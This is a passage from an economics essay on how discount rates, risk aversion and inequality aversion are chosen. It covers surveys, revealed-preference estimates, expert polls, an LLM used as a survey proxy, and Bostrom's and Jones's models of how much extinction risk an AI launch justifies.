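| | 10 units in year 100 | 13 units in year 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged today | 4.8 | 5.7 |
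| Judged in year 100 | 10 | 7.7 |

Today they plan to wait for the 13 units, but in year 100 they will take the 10. Neither would change course alone, since the patient person always wants to wait and the impatient one never does. The plan changes because the impatient person gives both dates so little weight today that the patient person's preference decides. By year 100, the earlier date is the present, and the impatient person gives it enough weight to change the decision.

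They could avoid reversals by averaging their rates and using ρ = 1.55% for everything. But then they would sometimes reject policies that both of them want. Consider a policy that brings 10 units of wellbeing now, costs 40 in 50 years and brings 35 in 100 years:

| | Now | In 50 years | In 100 years | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ρ = 0.1% | 10 | −38.1 | 31.7 | 3.6 |
| ρ = 3% | 10 | −9.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
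| ρ = 1.55% | 10 | −18.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 |

The impatient person approves because the cost is far away, and the patient person approves because the later benefit nearly makes up for the cost. Only the average of their discount rates, which neither of them uses, leads to rejecting the policy.

Voting doesn't help, because non-dictatorial voting methods produce intransitive choices, in which a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (Jackson and Yariv, 2011, *Collective Dynamic Choice*). In the paper's experiments, about three quarters of the participants who chose on behalf of others favoured the present in a way that was inconsistent over time, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

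So a uniform empirical method can produce incoherent values even with perfect data. The analyst in this example has measured everyone's ρ correctly, used only observed preferences and given everyone equal weight. The reversal is caused by disagreement between the people, which the analyst could measure more precisely with more data but not remove.

The group can avoid this problem if it doesn't have to apply the same rule afresh at every date. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency, which requires the best plan today to remain the best plan later, from time invariance, which requires preferences to stay the same when all the dates shift. One person with a constant ρ satisfies both, but a group can satisfy one without the other. Our two people could stay consistent by continuing to use today's valuations. In year 100 this would give the patient person about 95% of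 the weight and the impatient person 5%, so they would wait for the 13 units as planned. But if the people alive in year 100 are still evenly divided, the impatient half will wonder why a decision made a century earlier leaves them with almost no say.

### Planners who might change their minds

In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, Millner (2020) tries to reduce the disagreement instead of combining the conflicting views. Millner's planners each have their own theory of how to value the future, but accept that they might change their minds. Millner proves that all such planners agree on the discount rate for the very distant future, even if they agree on nothing else about time preference.

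An earlier version of the paper, Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, has a two-planner example that shows why. Suppose planner S starts with ρ = 0.1% and planner N with 3%, and each has a 2.5% chance a year of switching to the other's view. Their valuations are

V_S = U_S + (0.975 V_S′ + 0.025 V_N′)/1.001

V_N = U_N + (0.025 V_S′ + 0.975 V_N′)/1.03

where U is the value of this year's consumption and V′ is a valuation made next year. Each planner's view of next year is a mixture of both theories, next year's valuations contain a mixture for the year after, and so on. After enough rounds of mixing, the weight on future wellbeing shrinks at the same rate for both planners. In this example, the shared long-run ρ is about 1.16%. If the planners also disagree about η and the economy keeps growing, both end up using the lower η for the distant future.

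Planners who allow for a change of view still disagree about the near future, but allowing for it can have a large effect on policy. According to *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (2022), if planners allow for a change of view once every 40 years, the range of their estimates of the social cost of carbon becomes five times narrower.

The agreement depends on how likely the planners think they are to switch. The shared ρ is 0.79% if they put the chance at 1% a year and 1.53% if they put it at 50%, and it falls towards 0.1% as the chance approaches zero. So two groups of planners who start from the same pair of theories can settle on quite different rates. It is also unclear why planners should give weight to a view just because they might come to hold it. If S thinks moving to 3% would be a moral mistake, the chance of making that mistake gives S no reason to discount the future more today.

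### Coherent values from different sources

The conflicts in this section don't depend on where the analyst's numbers come from. A planner who uses γ = 5 for people whose own γ is 2 will overrule their preferences, whether the 5 comes from a moral principle or from an excellent study of insurance choices in another country. A policy model can fail Harsanyi's conditions even if its γ is an average of accurate measurements, because some of the people it describes will be more cautious than the average and some less.

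Mixed sources can satisfy every condition of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose an analyst takes people's attitudes to risk from their choices, adds up their utilities, and uses moral argument to decide how much weight each generation's utility should get. The theorem leaves those weights open, so it is equally compatible with a ρ of 0.1% and a ρ of 3%. Kaplow and Weisbach's rule recommends this combination of sources to a utilitarian. The analyst would still have to choose one of Eden's four responses, and either accept subsidies for saving or explain why not. Using moral argument to set the attitudes to risk as well would solve neither problem, and it would conflict with the Pareto principle whenever it led to a γ that people don't have.

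## What measurements show about people's attitudes to time, risk and inequality

An analyst has to measure people's attitudes in order to respect their own attitudes to risk, to infer ρ and η from behaviour as descriptivists do, or to use the public's stated views. These measurements are easier to trust if people give the same answer twice and different methods produce similar numbers.

### Asking the same people twice

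In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The results cover 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

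When nearly everyone preferred the same patient, people hardly ever changed their answers. On controversial pairs, they went against their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on average. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated pair. People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, which suggests they weren't being careless. They mostly changed their answers when the two patients were nearly tied according to their own priorities, which the researchers estimated from all their answers.

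Unfortunately, close calls are also the questions needed to estimate a parameter precisely. Suppose a survey asks whether people would approve Quiggin's transfer, in which only $70 of the $1,000 taken from a rich person reaches a poorer one. A person whose η is 3 will say yes without hesitation, which shows only that their η is well above 1. A person whose η is close to 1 will find the question hard and may answer differently next week. If these changes are random, they should largely cancel out in a big sample, so the average can be stable even when individual answers aren't. Boerstler and colleagues didn't test whether the average is stable.

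In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked about 2,900 Americans to read pairs of life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. They randomly varied each character's income, age at death, hardship at work and a few other details to estimate how much income people would trade for a longer life. Participants didn't have to judge small probabilities, as people do in the choices used to estimate the value of a statistical life. But the stories contained no gambles, so the answers can't be used to measure risk aversion over years of life.

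When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time (a correlation of 0.49 between the two answers), compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. We'd expect this result if people answered at random 30% of the time and otherwise followed a settled preference.

This much noise makes one person's answers a poor guide to that person's values, but it doesn't necessarily distort the average trade-off. Random answers weaken the measured effects of income and longevity in the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. A mistake that most people make in the same direction would not cancel out, and repeating the question wouldn't reveal it.

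### A language model's answers

Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave the pairs to a March 2026 version of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4. It chose immediately in one version of the task and reasoned first in the other. The human results were not yet public, so they couldn't have been in its training data. The percentages below follow from the correlations and regression coefficients in the paper.

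| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate choice | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the same choice again | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Agrees with a randomly chosen person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Income value of longevity, compared with people's | – | 45% higher | 127% higher |
| Income value of avoiding hardship at work, compared with people's | – | 31% lower | 75% higher |

GPT-5.4 is therefore a better predictor than another person of which life a stranger will choose, partly because its answers are less noisy. It also seems good at identifying the more popular story. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it does so for 86% of pairs when it chooses immediately and 92% when it reasons first, though with a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

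When the model reasoned before answering, it predicted people's choices better but matched the trade-offs behind them less closely. Its answers after reasoning implied a value for longevity more than twice as high as people's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. An analyst who used the version that best predicts choices would therefore get a worse estimate of how people trade income against years of life. The immediate answers were also flawed, because the order of the two stories affected them about five times as strongly as it affected people's answers, and in the opposite direction.

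GPT-5.4's consistency is also no evidence that it is right, since a model can make the same mistake every time. At best, it gives an inexpensive estimate of what a typical American would say. Telling it the respondent's age, family situation and general attitudes didn't noticeably improve its predictions, so it can't yet stand in for people who disagree with the majority. Any doubts about using surveys to set policy parameters also apply to using predictions of surveys.

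### Several routes to η in Britain

Different kinds of behaviour can be evidence about the same parameter. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) cites the economists Ben Groom and David Maddison, who argue that η in Britain lies between 1.5 and 2. Groom and Maddison's 2019 estimates use four revealed-preference techniques, each with its own assumption.

| Evidence | Main assumption | η |
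| --- | --- | --- |
| Income tax rates | Taxes take an equal amount of wellbeing from everyone | 1.5 |
| Household consumption and interest rates | Households can borrow and save freely | 1.6 |
| Spending on food | The benefit of food doesn't depend on what else people consume | 3.6 |
| Spending on insurance | The chance of a claim is constant | 2.2 |

The tax technique compares the share of income that people pay in tax with the rate on their last pound. If tax takes the same amount of wellbeing from everyone, then

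η = ln(1 − marginal rate)/ln(1 − average rate).

If someone pays 20% of their income in tax, and 30% on the last pound, equal sacrifice implies an η of ln(0.7)/ln(0.8) ≈ 1.6. The more steeply taxes rise with income, the higher the implied η.

Groom and Maddison combined these estimates with an earlier one of 1.3 from surveys of life satisfaction. The pooled η is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.44 to 1.61. The British government's official guidance uses an η of 1, which is below that interval. With the guidance's ρ of 1.5% and growth of 2%, raising η to 1.5 raises the discount rate from 3.5% to 4.5%. The value today of a $1,000 loss in 100 years then drops from $32 to $12.

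The separate estimates are statistically compatible with a single η. This helps descriptivists, because if the estimates conflicted, they could choose whichever kind of behaviour gave the answer they wanted. But the test is fairly weak, because some of the estimates are imprecise. The one from food spending has a standard error of 2.2, so it is compatible with almost any proposed value. The tax estimate is by far the most precise and gets about 85% of the weight in the pooled figure. Without it, the pooled η is 1.6 and the interval still excludes 1, so the case against the official value doesn't depend only on the tax estimate.

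Agreement between the techniques also can't show that behaviour is the right source for η. Four ways of observing how British people tax, save, eat and insure themselves might all give 1.5 even if a different value would put the right weight on richer descendants. Still, the behavioural studies do produce a fairly narrow range, which gives some force to Mintz-Woo's complaint that no moral theory picks out η = 2 over η = 2.5.

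### Attitudes to risk, inequality and time

The British estimates come from different groups of people in different situations. In *Siblings, not triplets*, Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009) asked one group of more than 3,000 people about risk, income inequality today and income inequality over time. The standard model uses one η for all three, but the three attitudes were only weakly correlated, so how much someone dislikes gambling with their income is a poor guide to how much they mind inequality.

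The median answers were also far apart, at between 3 and 5 for risk, between 2 and 3 for inequality and 8.8 for time. With ρ = 0.1% and growth of 1.3%, a $1,000 loss in 100 years is worth two cents today at η = 8.8 and $70 at η = 2. An analyst who used stated preference for every parameter could still reach almost any conclusion about climate policy, depending on which of these answers they used for η.

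Noise probably accounts for some of the weak correlation. If people answered questions about risk and inequality as inconsistently as Abdel Haq's participants chose between life stories, even perfectly matched attitudes would show a correlation of only about 0.5. But random noise wouldn't by itself explain why the medians differ so much. Groom and Maddison suspect that the hypothetical scenarios influenced the answers, which would make the answers a poor guide to anyone's values. Or people may really think about the three questions differently, in which case a single η misrepresents their attitudes however carefully an economist measures it.

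Average attitudes to risk and inequality can also be similar when the two attitudes are only weakly correlated across people. Suppose half the population has an η of 1 for risk and 2 for inequality, and the other half has the reverse. Both averages are 1.5, so a study of insurance and a study of taxes would produce the same estimate, although nobody has the same η for both. Similar averages therefore don't show that one number describes each person, and the Pareto principle requires a planner to respect individuals' preferences.

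### Patience and risk-taking in 76 countries

A country's average patience is also largely unrelated to its average willingness to take risks. This finding comes from *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2024), which uses surveys by the economist Armin Falk and co-authors in 76 countries with about 85% of the world's population. Noise in individual answers is a less likely explanation here, since averaging over a country removes much of it. But comparing countries doesn't show whether patience and risk-taking go together within each country.

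Dong and colleagues then ask what the social cost of carbon would be if a global planner adopted each country's attitudes in turn. The median country's attitudes imply about $10 per ton of carbon (a ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide). The views of the median expert in *Discounting disentangled* imply $24. Giving more populous countries more weight lowers the median country's figure to $4, because their people tend to be more impatient. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts' values differ systematically from the world population's, and that published estimates of the social cost of carbon are too high.

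Falk's surveys produce scores for patience and risk-taking, though, not values of ρ and η. To convert them, Dong and colleagues matched the 5th and 95th percentiles of the countries' scores to the same percentiles of the experts' answers. This assumes that the most and least patient countries are about as far apart as the most and least patient experts. The survey scores can therefore show only where a country falls within a range set by the experts. When Dong and colleagues matched only European and North American countries to the experts, the worldwide results looked much like the experts' own.

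Falk's surveys measure how impatient people are in their own lives and how willing they are to take personal risks, but a planner would use the answers to set values for society. Dong and colleagues assume that these social values are proportional to the personal ones. Heal and colleagues object to using bond yields on the grounds that private impatience is poor evidence of how much later generations matter, and that objection applies to these surveys too.

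A descriptivist who accepts the conversion has to decide whether to average the attitudes or the resulting estimates of the social cost of carbon. The mean of the 76 estimates is $15, but averaging the attitudes first gives $9. The mean estimate is higher because the social cost of carbon rises disproportionately as ρ and η fall, so the most patient countries raise the mean.

### Discounting health and money

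The same person can discount money and health at different rates. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting health and money*, interviewed 505 people aged 30 to 50 at home in the Paris region. Most earlier studies assumed that wellbeing rises in proportion to money or health. If extra money adds less and less to a person's wellbeing, this assumption can make them look more impatient than they are.

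The interviewers used what Attema and colleagues call the direct method. They asked people to imagine 20 years with mild but constant back pain, and a treatment that removes the pain either for the first part of the period or for the rest of it. The interviewer moved the dividing point until the person had no preference. Someone who doesn't discount will be indifferent when each part lasts ten years. If a person is indifferent between the first nine years and the last eleven, their discount rate is about 2%. If the dividing point is seven years, the rate is about 6.4%. How much the person values being free of pain makes no difference, because both options offer the same relief. For money, people imagined 20% more purchasing power instead of the treatment.

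The median discount rate was 2.2% for health and 6.5% for money. At these rates, a gain in health 20 years from now counts 65% as much as the same gain today, and a gain in purchasing power counts 28% as much. People who were impatient about money were only slightly more likely to be impatient about health (a rank correlation of 0.22). About 44% had a negative rate for health and 30% had one for money, meaning they would rather have the good years later.

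These individual rates are rough. The interviewers moved the dividing point in whole years, and a shift of half a year changes the implied rate by about one percentage point. The choices were also hypothetical, so people lost nothing by answering carelessly. The difference between the medians is more reliable, because the same people answered both sets of questions in an almost identical format.

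The difference between the discount rates for money and health may not reflect two rates of pure time preference. Attema and colleagues point out that incomes usually grow faster than health, which gives people a reason to discount money more. The term ηg in the Ramsey rule represents this reason. With growth of 2%, an η of about 2 would account for the whole gap, and the same ρ of 2.2% would fit both goods. However, people answering the money questions were told to take their current purchasing power as the baseline throughout, so this explanation works only if they ignored that instruction and thought about the raises they expected.

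In either case, using the same method throughout would not produce the same rate for every good. A descriptivist who takes r from bond yields and applies it to health assumes that people discount health and money at the same rate, which the typical person in this study does not. Using a separate rate for each good would match participants' answers more closely, but those answers concern their own next 20 years, and people born in 2100 may have a different claim on us.

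### What experts recommend

Weitzman's 2001 survey asked only for r. Drupp and colleagues surveyed 627 economists who had published on discounting and asked separately for ρ, η, growth, the risk-free interest rate and the recommended r for public projects lasting more than a century. Of those surveyed, 185 gave numbers.

| | Median | Mean | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ρ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% |
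| η | 1 | 1.35 | 1 |
| Growth | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 2% |
| Recommended r | 2% | 2.3% | 2% |

The recommended rates ranged from 0% to 10%, but more than three quarters of the economists said they would be comfortable with 2%. They disagreed more about how to choose a rate. Drupp and colleagues asked how much weight a government should give to justice towards future generations and how much to expected financial returns. About 80% gave some weight to both, 14% relied only on justice and 5% only on returns. On average, they gave justice 62% of the weight. An economist who relied only on returns would typically recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice.

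Most of these experts therefore support mixing in some form. But the question was about r as a whole, so their answers don't show whether they would take ρ from moral argument and η from behaviour, or choose a compromise between two values of r. Such a compromise can make it unclear which question the result answers, as it can with Goulder and Williams's two discount rates.

The experts' own parameters don't combine into the rates they recommend either. Putting each economist's ρ, η and growth forecast into the Ramsey rule gives an average r of 3.5%, well above the average recommendation of 2.3%. The gap may not be a mistake, because uncertainty about growth is a good reason to use a lower rate than the simple rule gives, and the economists who mentioned uncertainty in their comments recommended rates about 0.7 points lower than the others. But a government still can't take the median ρ and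 η from the survey, apply the simple rule, and claim to be following the experts' advice on r.

In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting. The mean recommended r was 2.27% in both groups, and all but one of the philosophers who gave a range of acceptable rates included 2% in it. But only 15 of the 29 philosophers who responded gave any numbers, and some questions got as few as ten answers. With so few people, a real difference between the groups could easily go unnoticed.

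The groups did differ on ρ. The philosophers' median was 0% and the economists' was 0.5%, and 64% of the philosophers chose zero compared with 25% of the economists. Philosophers also gave more weight to justice, 79% on average. In written comments, economists mostly wanted to improve the standard model, for example by allowing for uncertainty or for the growing scarcity of natural goods, while philosophers more often wanted to replace it with an approach based on rights, duties or sustainability. Some in each group accepted a small positive ρ because humanity might go extinct.

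Half of the philosophers recommended an r equal to their own forecast of the risk-free interest rate, as a descriptivist would, while only 27% of the economists did. This is odd, because philosophers are among the people most committed to moral argument, but it could be a coincidence in such a small sample.

Nesje and colleagues also ran a climate model with each group's median values, which were ρ = 0.5% and η = 1 for economists and ρ = 0.075% and η = 1.25 for philosophers. Both sets of values led to about 1.4°C of warming by the end of the century and a social cost of carbon slightly above $200 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2020. A government using this model could therefore adopt a climate policy without deciding which group has the better reasons.

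The agreement depends on growth, as it does with Weitzman's pairs of ρ and η. The table applies the Ramsey rule to the economists' and the philosophers' values.

| Growth | Economists' r | $1,000 loss in 100 years | Philosophers' r | $1,000 loss in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6% | 2.1% | $125 | 2.1% | $128 |
| 0% | 0.5% | $607 | 0.1% | $928 |
| −1% | −0.5% | $1,650 | −1.2% | $3,260 |

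If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, the philosophers' values justify spending about twice as much as the economists' to prevent the same loss. A government that adopts a fixed rate of 2% because both groups find it acceptable would value the loss at $138 in all three cases. If growth stops, that is far too little by either group's values.

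## How models of AI deployment and AI safety spending choose their parameters

An analyst needs more than a 2% discount rate on consumption to judge whether a government should launch a powerful AI system, because much of what people stand to gain or lose is years of life. The analyst also has to decide whose lives count, how much a late year of life matters, and how large a gamble with everyone's life is acceptable. Bostrom draws his answers to these three questions from different kinds of sources.

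People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and that a failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the launch succeeded, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching now therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the chance of failure. This is true for any p below 97%.

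Later versions of the model add the option of waiting while safety research lowers p, and they add these value judgments:

| Value judgment | Bostrom's choice | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose lives count | Only people alive today | Moral stance |
| ρ | 3% (also 1.5% and 5%) | None given |
| Quality of life after a successful launch | Twice as good as now (also ten times) | Assumption |
| γ over years of life | 0.26 (also 0.15 and 0.35) | Health economics |
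| Priority to the worse off | Discussed, but not in the calculations | Moral argument |

Bostrom calls a 3% discount rate "medium" and "standard" without saying where it comes from. He limits the rate to pure time preference because the model already includes the risk of dying. If the rate also reflected people's worry that they won't live to enjoy the later years, the model would count that risk twice.

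The source for γ is more specific. Studies have found that people value a lifespan of t years roughly in proportion to t^α, with α usually between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom sets γ = 1 − α and uses 0.26 as its middle value. These studies ask about hypothetical lifespans, so the number is based on stated preferences. The model applies γ to a person's total life-years after discounting them and adjusting for quality.

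### Changing the source of one parameter

A simpler calculation than any of Bostrom's shows how much these numbers matter. Suppose the only options are to launch now or never, and a successful launch makes life longer but no better. With a constant death rate m, a person has a chance of e^(−mt) of being alive in t years, and a year of life at that point counts e^(−ρt) as much as a year now. Adding up all future years gives 1/(m + ρ) discounted years. If the value of a life is this total raised to the power 1 − γ, and immediate death has a value of zero, the highest acceptable risk is

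p = 1 − ((m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ))^(1 − γ),

where m₀ = 1/40 is the death rate without the system and m₁ = 1/1,400 is the rate with it.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ρ = 0% | 97% | 93% |
| ρ = 3% | 44% | 35% |

The discount rate, which has no stated source, affects the result here far more than the level of risk aversion, which is supported by studies. At a 3% discount rate, 40 years of life count as 18 and 1,400 years count as 33, so the extra 1,360 years count as only about 14. Even immortality would raise the acceptable risk only from 44% to 45%.

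It isn't obvious where the value of ρ should come from. Stern's argument for a ρ near zero was about people born later, whom Bostrom's model leaves out. In this model, ρ measures how people weigh the later years of their own lives. Heal and colleagues consider personal impatience a poor guide to what we owe later generations, but a descriptivist would want evidence of it here. Bostrom's moral position on whose interests count therefore changes which evidence about ρ is relevant.

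The evidence on personal impatience varies widely. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments that puts the average adult's discount rate at about 33% a year, while macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. The table shows the highest acceptable risk with these rates and with the medians from Attema and colleagues' interviews near Paris.

| Source of the discount rate | Rate | γ = 0 | γ = 0.26 |
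| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No discounting | 0% | 97% | 93% |
| Paris interviews, health | 2.2% | 52% | 42% |
| Bostrom's medium value | 3% | 44% | 35% |
| Typical macroeconomic model | 5% | 32% | 25% |
| Paris interviews, money | 6.5% | 27% | 21% |
| Average across experiments | 33% | 7% | 5% |

An analyst who took ρ only from people's choices and answers could still defend any limit from about 5% to about 50%. The health interviews seem the best match because they asked about healthy years rather than money, but they covered only the next 20 years, and nobody has experience of choosing between the 200th and the 900th year of their life.

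### Counting the same thing twice

Some of these discount rates may reflect the risk of death rather than pure time preference. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people discount the future only because they might die, either individually (with a yearly chance m) or along with everyone else (with a yearly chance M). A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M), so their observed discount rate is roughly m + M. A society of constant size that cares about its descendants as much as its current members discounts at only M, because births offset individual deaths but not extinction.

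An analyst who takes ρ from behaviour and puts it into a model with its own death rates may count the risk of death twice. If people discounted at 3% a year partly because they faced a 2.5% yearly chance of dying, their pure time preference would be only 0.5%. In the simplified launch model, using 0.5% instead of 3% raises the acceptable risk from 44% to 81%, or from 35% to 71% with γ = 0.26. Bostrom's definition of ρ rules out this mistake in principle, but without a source for the 3%, nobody can check whether it fits the definition.

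The same problem arises for extinction. Stern's ρ of 0.1% consists entirely of extinction risk, so a model that tracks extinction separately should leave it out. For rates estimated from behaviour, the size of the correction depends on how likely people think extinction is. Growiec and Prettner think political decisions are mostly made as if M were close to zero. If so, observed rates may contain little extinction risk to remove. If the public came to expect a 1% yearly chance of extinction from AI, observed impatience could rise by about a percentage point even if no one's values changed.

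γ may overlap with ρ too. With α = 0.74, 40 years of life are worth 1.67 times as much as 20 years. But someone who discounts later years at 2% and doesn't mind gambling with discounted years would value the two lifespans in exactly the same ratio. Unless the researchers separated discounting from risk aversion, both descriptions fit the answer equally well, and a model that uses both numbers applies the same preference twice.

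The two descriptions give very different results when lifespans are much longer than those in the studies. The acceptable risk is 93% with γ = 0.26 and no discounting, but 54% with γ = 0 and a 2% discount rate. As with ρ and η in climate models, an analyst who infers both γ and the discount rate from behaviour has to estimate them jointly.

### When the launch can wait

The thresholds above assume a choice between now and never. If safety research can make a later launch safer, Bostrom would often wait even when launching now beats never launching. Let s be the rate at which research reduces the risk. When life after launch is longer but no better and γ = 0, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

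p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + s).

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Bostrom's formulas then give the following waiting times:

| ρ | Life after launch is no better | Life after launch is twice as good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

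If the launch only lengthens life, the benefits come decades later, so impatient people would rather protect the years they already have. They don't want to wait if the launch also doubles the quality of life, because that benefit starts at once. An analyst therefore has to forecast what life after the launch would be like before calling a high discount rate cautious or reckless.

At ρ = 3%, the risk on the launch date is about 15% if life gets no better and 25% if it becomes twice as good. Both are well below the limits that apply when the only choice is between launching now and never launching. Adding γ = 0.26 generally lengthens the wait. Bostrom also considers a model in which research speeds up once the finished system is available for testing, and there he often recommends pausing for a few months or years at that stage.

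### Who is worse off

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off would usually bring the launch forward. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them will die if they have to wait. But this depends on how lifespan affects who counts as worse off:

- If people with fewer years left are worse off, the old get extra weight, which favours an earlier launch.
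- If people who have lived fewer years are worse off, the young get extra weight, which favours a later one.
- If people with shorter total lives are worse off, older people in rich countries mostly get extra weight, because the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. In poor countries the effect is unclear.
- If what matters is reaching about 70, the young get extra weight and also have more to lose, so the launch should come much later.

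Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived fewer years gives someone a stronger claim to extra years of life. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would keep them alive until 50. If there is only one dose, it seems odd to say the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

Bostrom also doubts that years after 70 matter less, since they may seem unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Part of the evidence is a survey of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The survey shows that many old people value the time they have left, even in poor health, but it doesn't settle how a society should weigh their claim against a young person's.

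### Gambling lives for consumption

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should keep using an AI that could kill everyone. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% but also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Whether another year of AI use is worthwhile depends on v, the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Another year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worthwhile as long as v is below 10%/1% = 10. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today. US estimates of the value of a statistical life are around $10 million, which is $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, or about six times average annual consumption of $40,000.

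As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose by dying, so v rises. Society should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. If c is consumption relative to today's, then v = 6 + ln c at γ = 1 and v = 7c − 1 at γ = 2, which leads to very different stopping points:

| γ over consumption | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
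| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With γ = 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. On a scale where a year of life today is worth 6 and being dead is worth 0, even infinite consumption makes a year worth only 7. Jones finds that if the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year, a planner with γ = 2 should accept no more than a 7% risk of extinction to get infinite consumption immediately. With γ = 1, there is no upper limit, and the planner should accept any extinction risk below 100%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar change at γ = 1 in a model where faster growth gradually makes extinction more likely.

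The value of a statistical life matters about as much as γ. Repeating Jones's calculation with other values of v gives these total risks:

| Value of a year of life today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years' consumption | 50% | 10% |
| 6 years' consumption | 33% | 4% |
| 9 years' consumption | 10% | 1% |

These results also depend on a risk that Jones says is made up for illustration. If each year of use carried a 2% chance of extinction, v would have to be below 5, and when v is 6, society should never start using the AI at any of these values of γ.

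Jones uses more than one method to set parameters. The value of a statistical life comes from revealed preference. The values of γ come from common practice in macroeconomics, but Jones also finds it "unappealing" that γ = 1 would justify almost any risk for infinite consumption, and sees this as consistent with the profession's focus on higher values. Dasgupta's saving test also judges a parameter by its implications. Someone who thinks parameters should come only from behaviour couldn't object to γ = 1 on these grounds.

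Even if everyone has the same γ, people with different levels of consumption will disagree about how long to use the AI. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want to use it for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%. For someone who consumes twice the average, v is already 13, so they would never want to start. A government can't expose one of them to the risk without exposing the other, so it has to decide whose trade-off to follow.

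### Two parameters called γ

Jones's results change again if the AI also improves medicine. If a successful launch raises growth to 10% and cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable one-time risk rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. The two risks are now much closer proportionally, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

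In Jones's model, γ measures aversion to risk over consumption within a year, and the value of a life is the discounted sum of the value of its years. In Bostrom's model, γ measures aversion to risk over the total number of discounted life-years. So Jones's planner is risk-neutral over discounted life-years (a γ of 0 in Bostrom's model), however risk-averse they are over consumption.

Suppose that AI changes only death rates, consumption stays constant, and nobody new is born. Jones's planner then accepts a risk of up to 1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ), which is the simplified launch formula with γ = 0. With Bostrom's death rates and ρ = 3%, the limit is 44% whether Jones's γ is 1, 2 or 3, but an analyst who puts γ = 2 into Bostrom's formula gets a limit of zero.

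The limit on acceptable risk is zero because Bostrom values x discounted life-years at x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 2 this is −1/x, which falls without bound as x approaches zero. Immediate death means x = 0, so no benefit can make up for even a one-in-a-billion chance of it. With no discounting, the acceptable risk is 30% at γ = 0.9, 3.5% at γ = 0.99, and zero from γ = 1 upwards. Jones avoids this by adding a constant to the value of each year, so that death has a value of zero and life is worth more.

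Using γ = 2 in Bostrom's formula also leads to plans that the planner would later abandon. With no discounting, a planner would agree today to a launch one year from now at a risk of up to about 2%, because everyone would have another year of life even if the launch failed. By launch day, that year has passed and failure again means zero further years, so the planner would refuse any risk.

So γ = 2 is an ordinary value for gambles over consumption but an extreme one for gambles over years of life, even though economists use the same name and almost the same formula for both. An analyst could use a uniform method, estimating both values of γ from people's choices under risk, and still get nonsense by using one model's value in the other.

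Health economists also use a γ for gambles over quality of life. Lakdawalla and Phelps (2019), in *Evaluation of Medical Technologies with Uncertain Benefits*, allow for aversion to these gambles but assume that people are neutral about gambles over survival. That assumption corresponds to γ = 0 for years of life, compared with Bostrom's 0.26. They estimate that ignoring aversion to quality-of-life risks could undervalue treatments for severe illnesses by as much as a factor of ten. An analyst who takes γ from health economics therefore still has to decide which kind of gamble it should cover and which health economists to follow.

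Neither model includes a separate term for attitudes to risks that a whole society shares. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. Bostrom notes that p can stand for the expected share of people who die. A planner who considers extinction worse than the same expected number of deaths needs a term like H in Kelleher and Wagner's formula.

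### Safety spending and the value of a life

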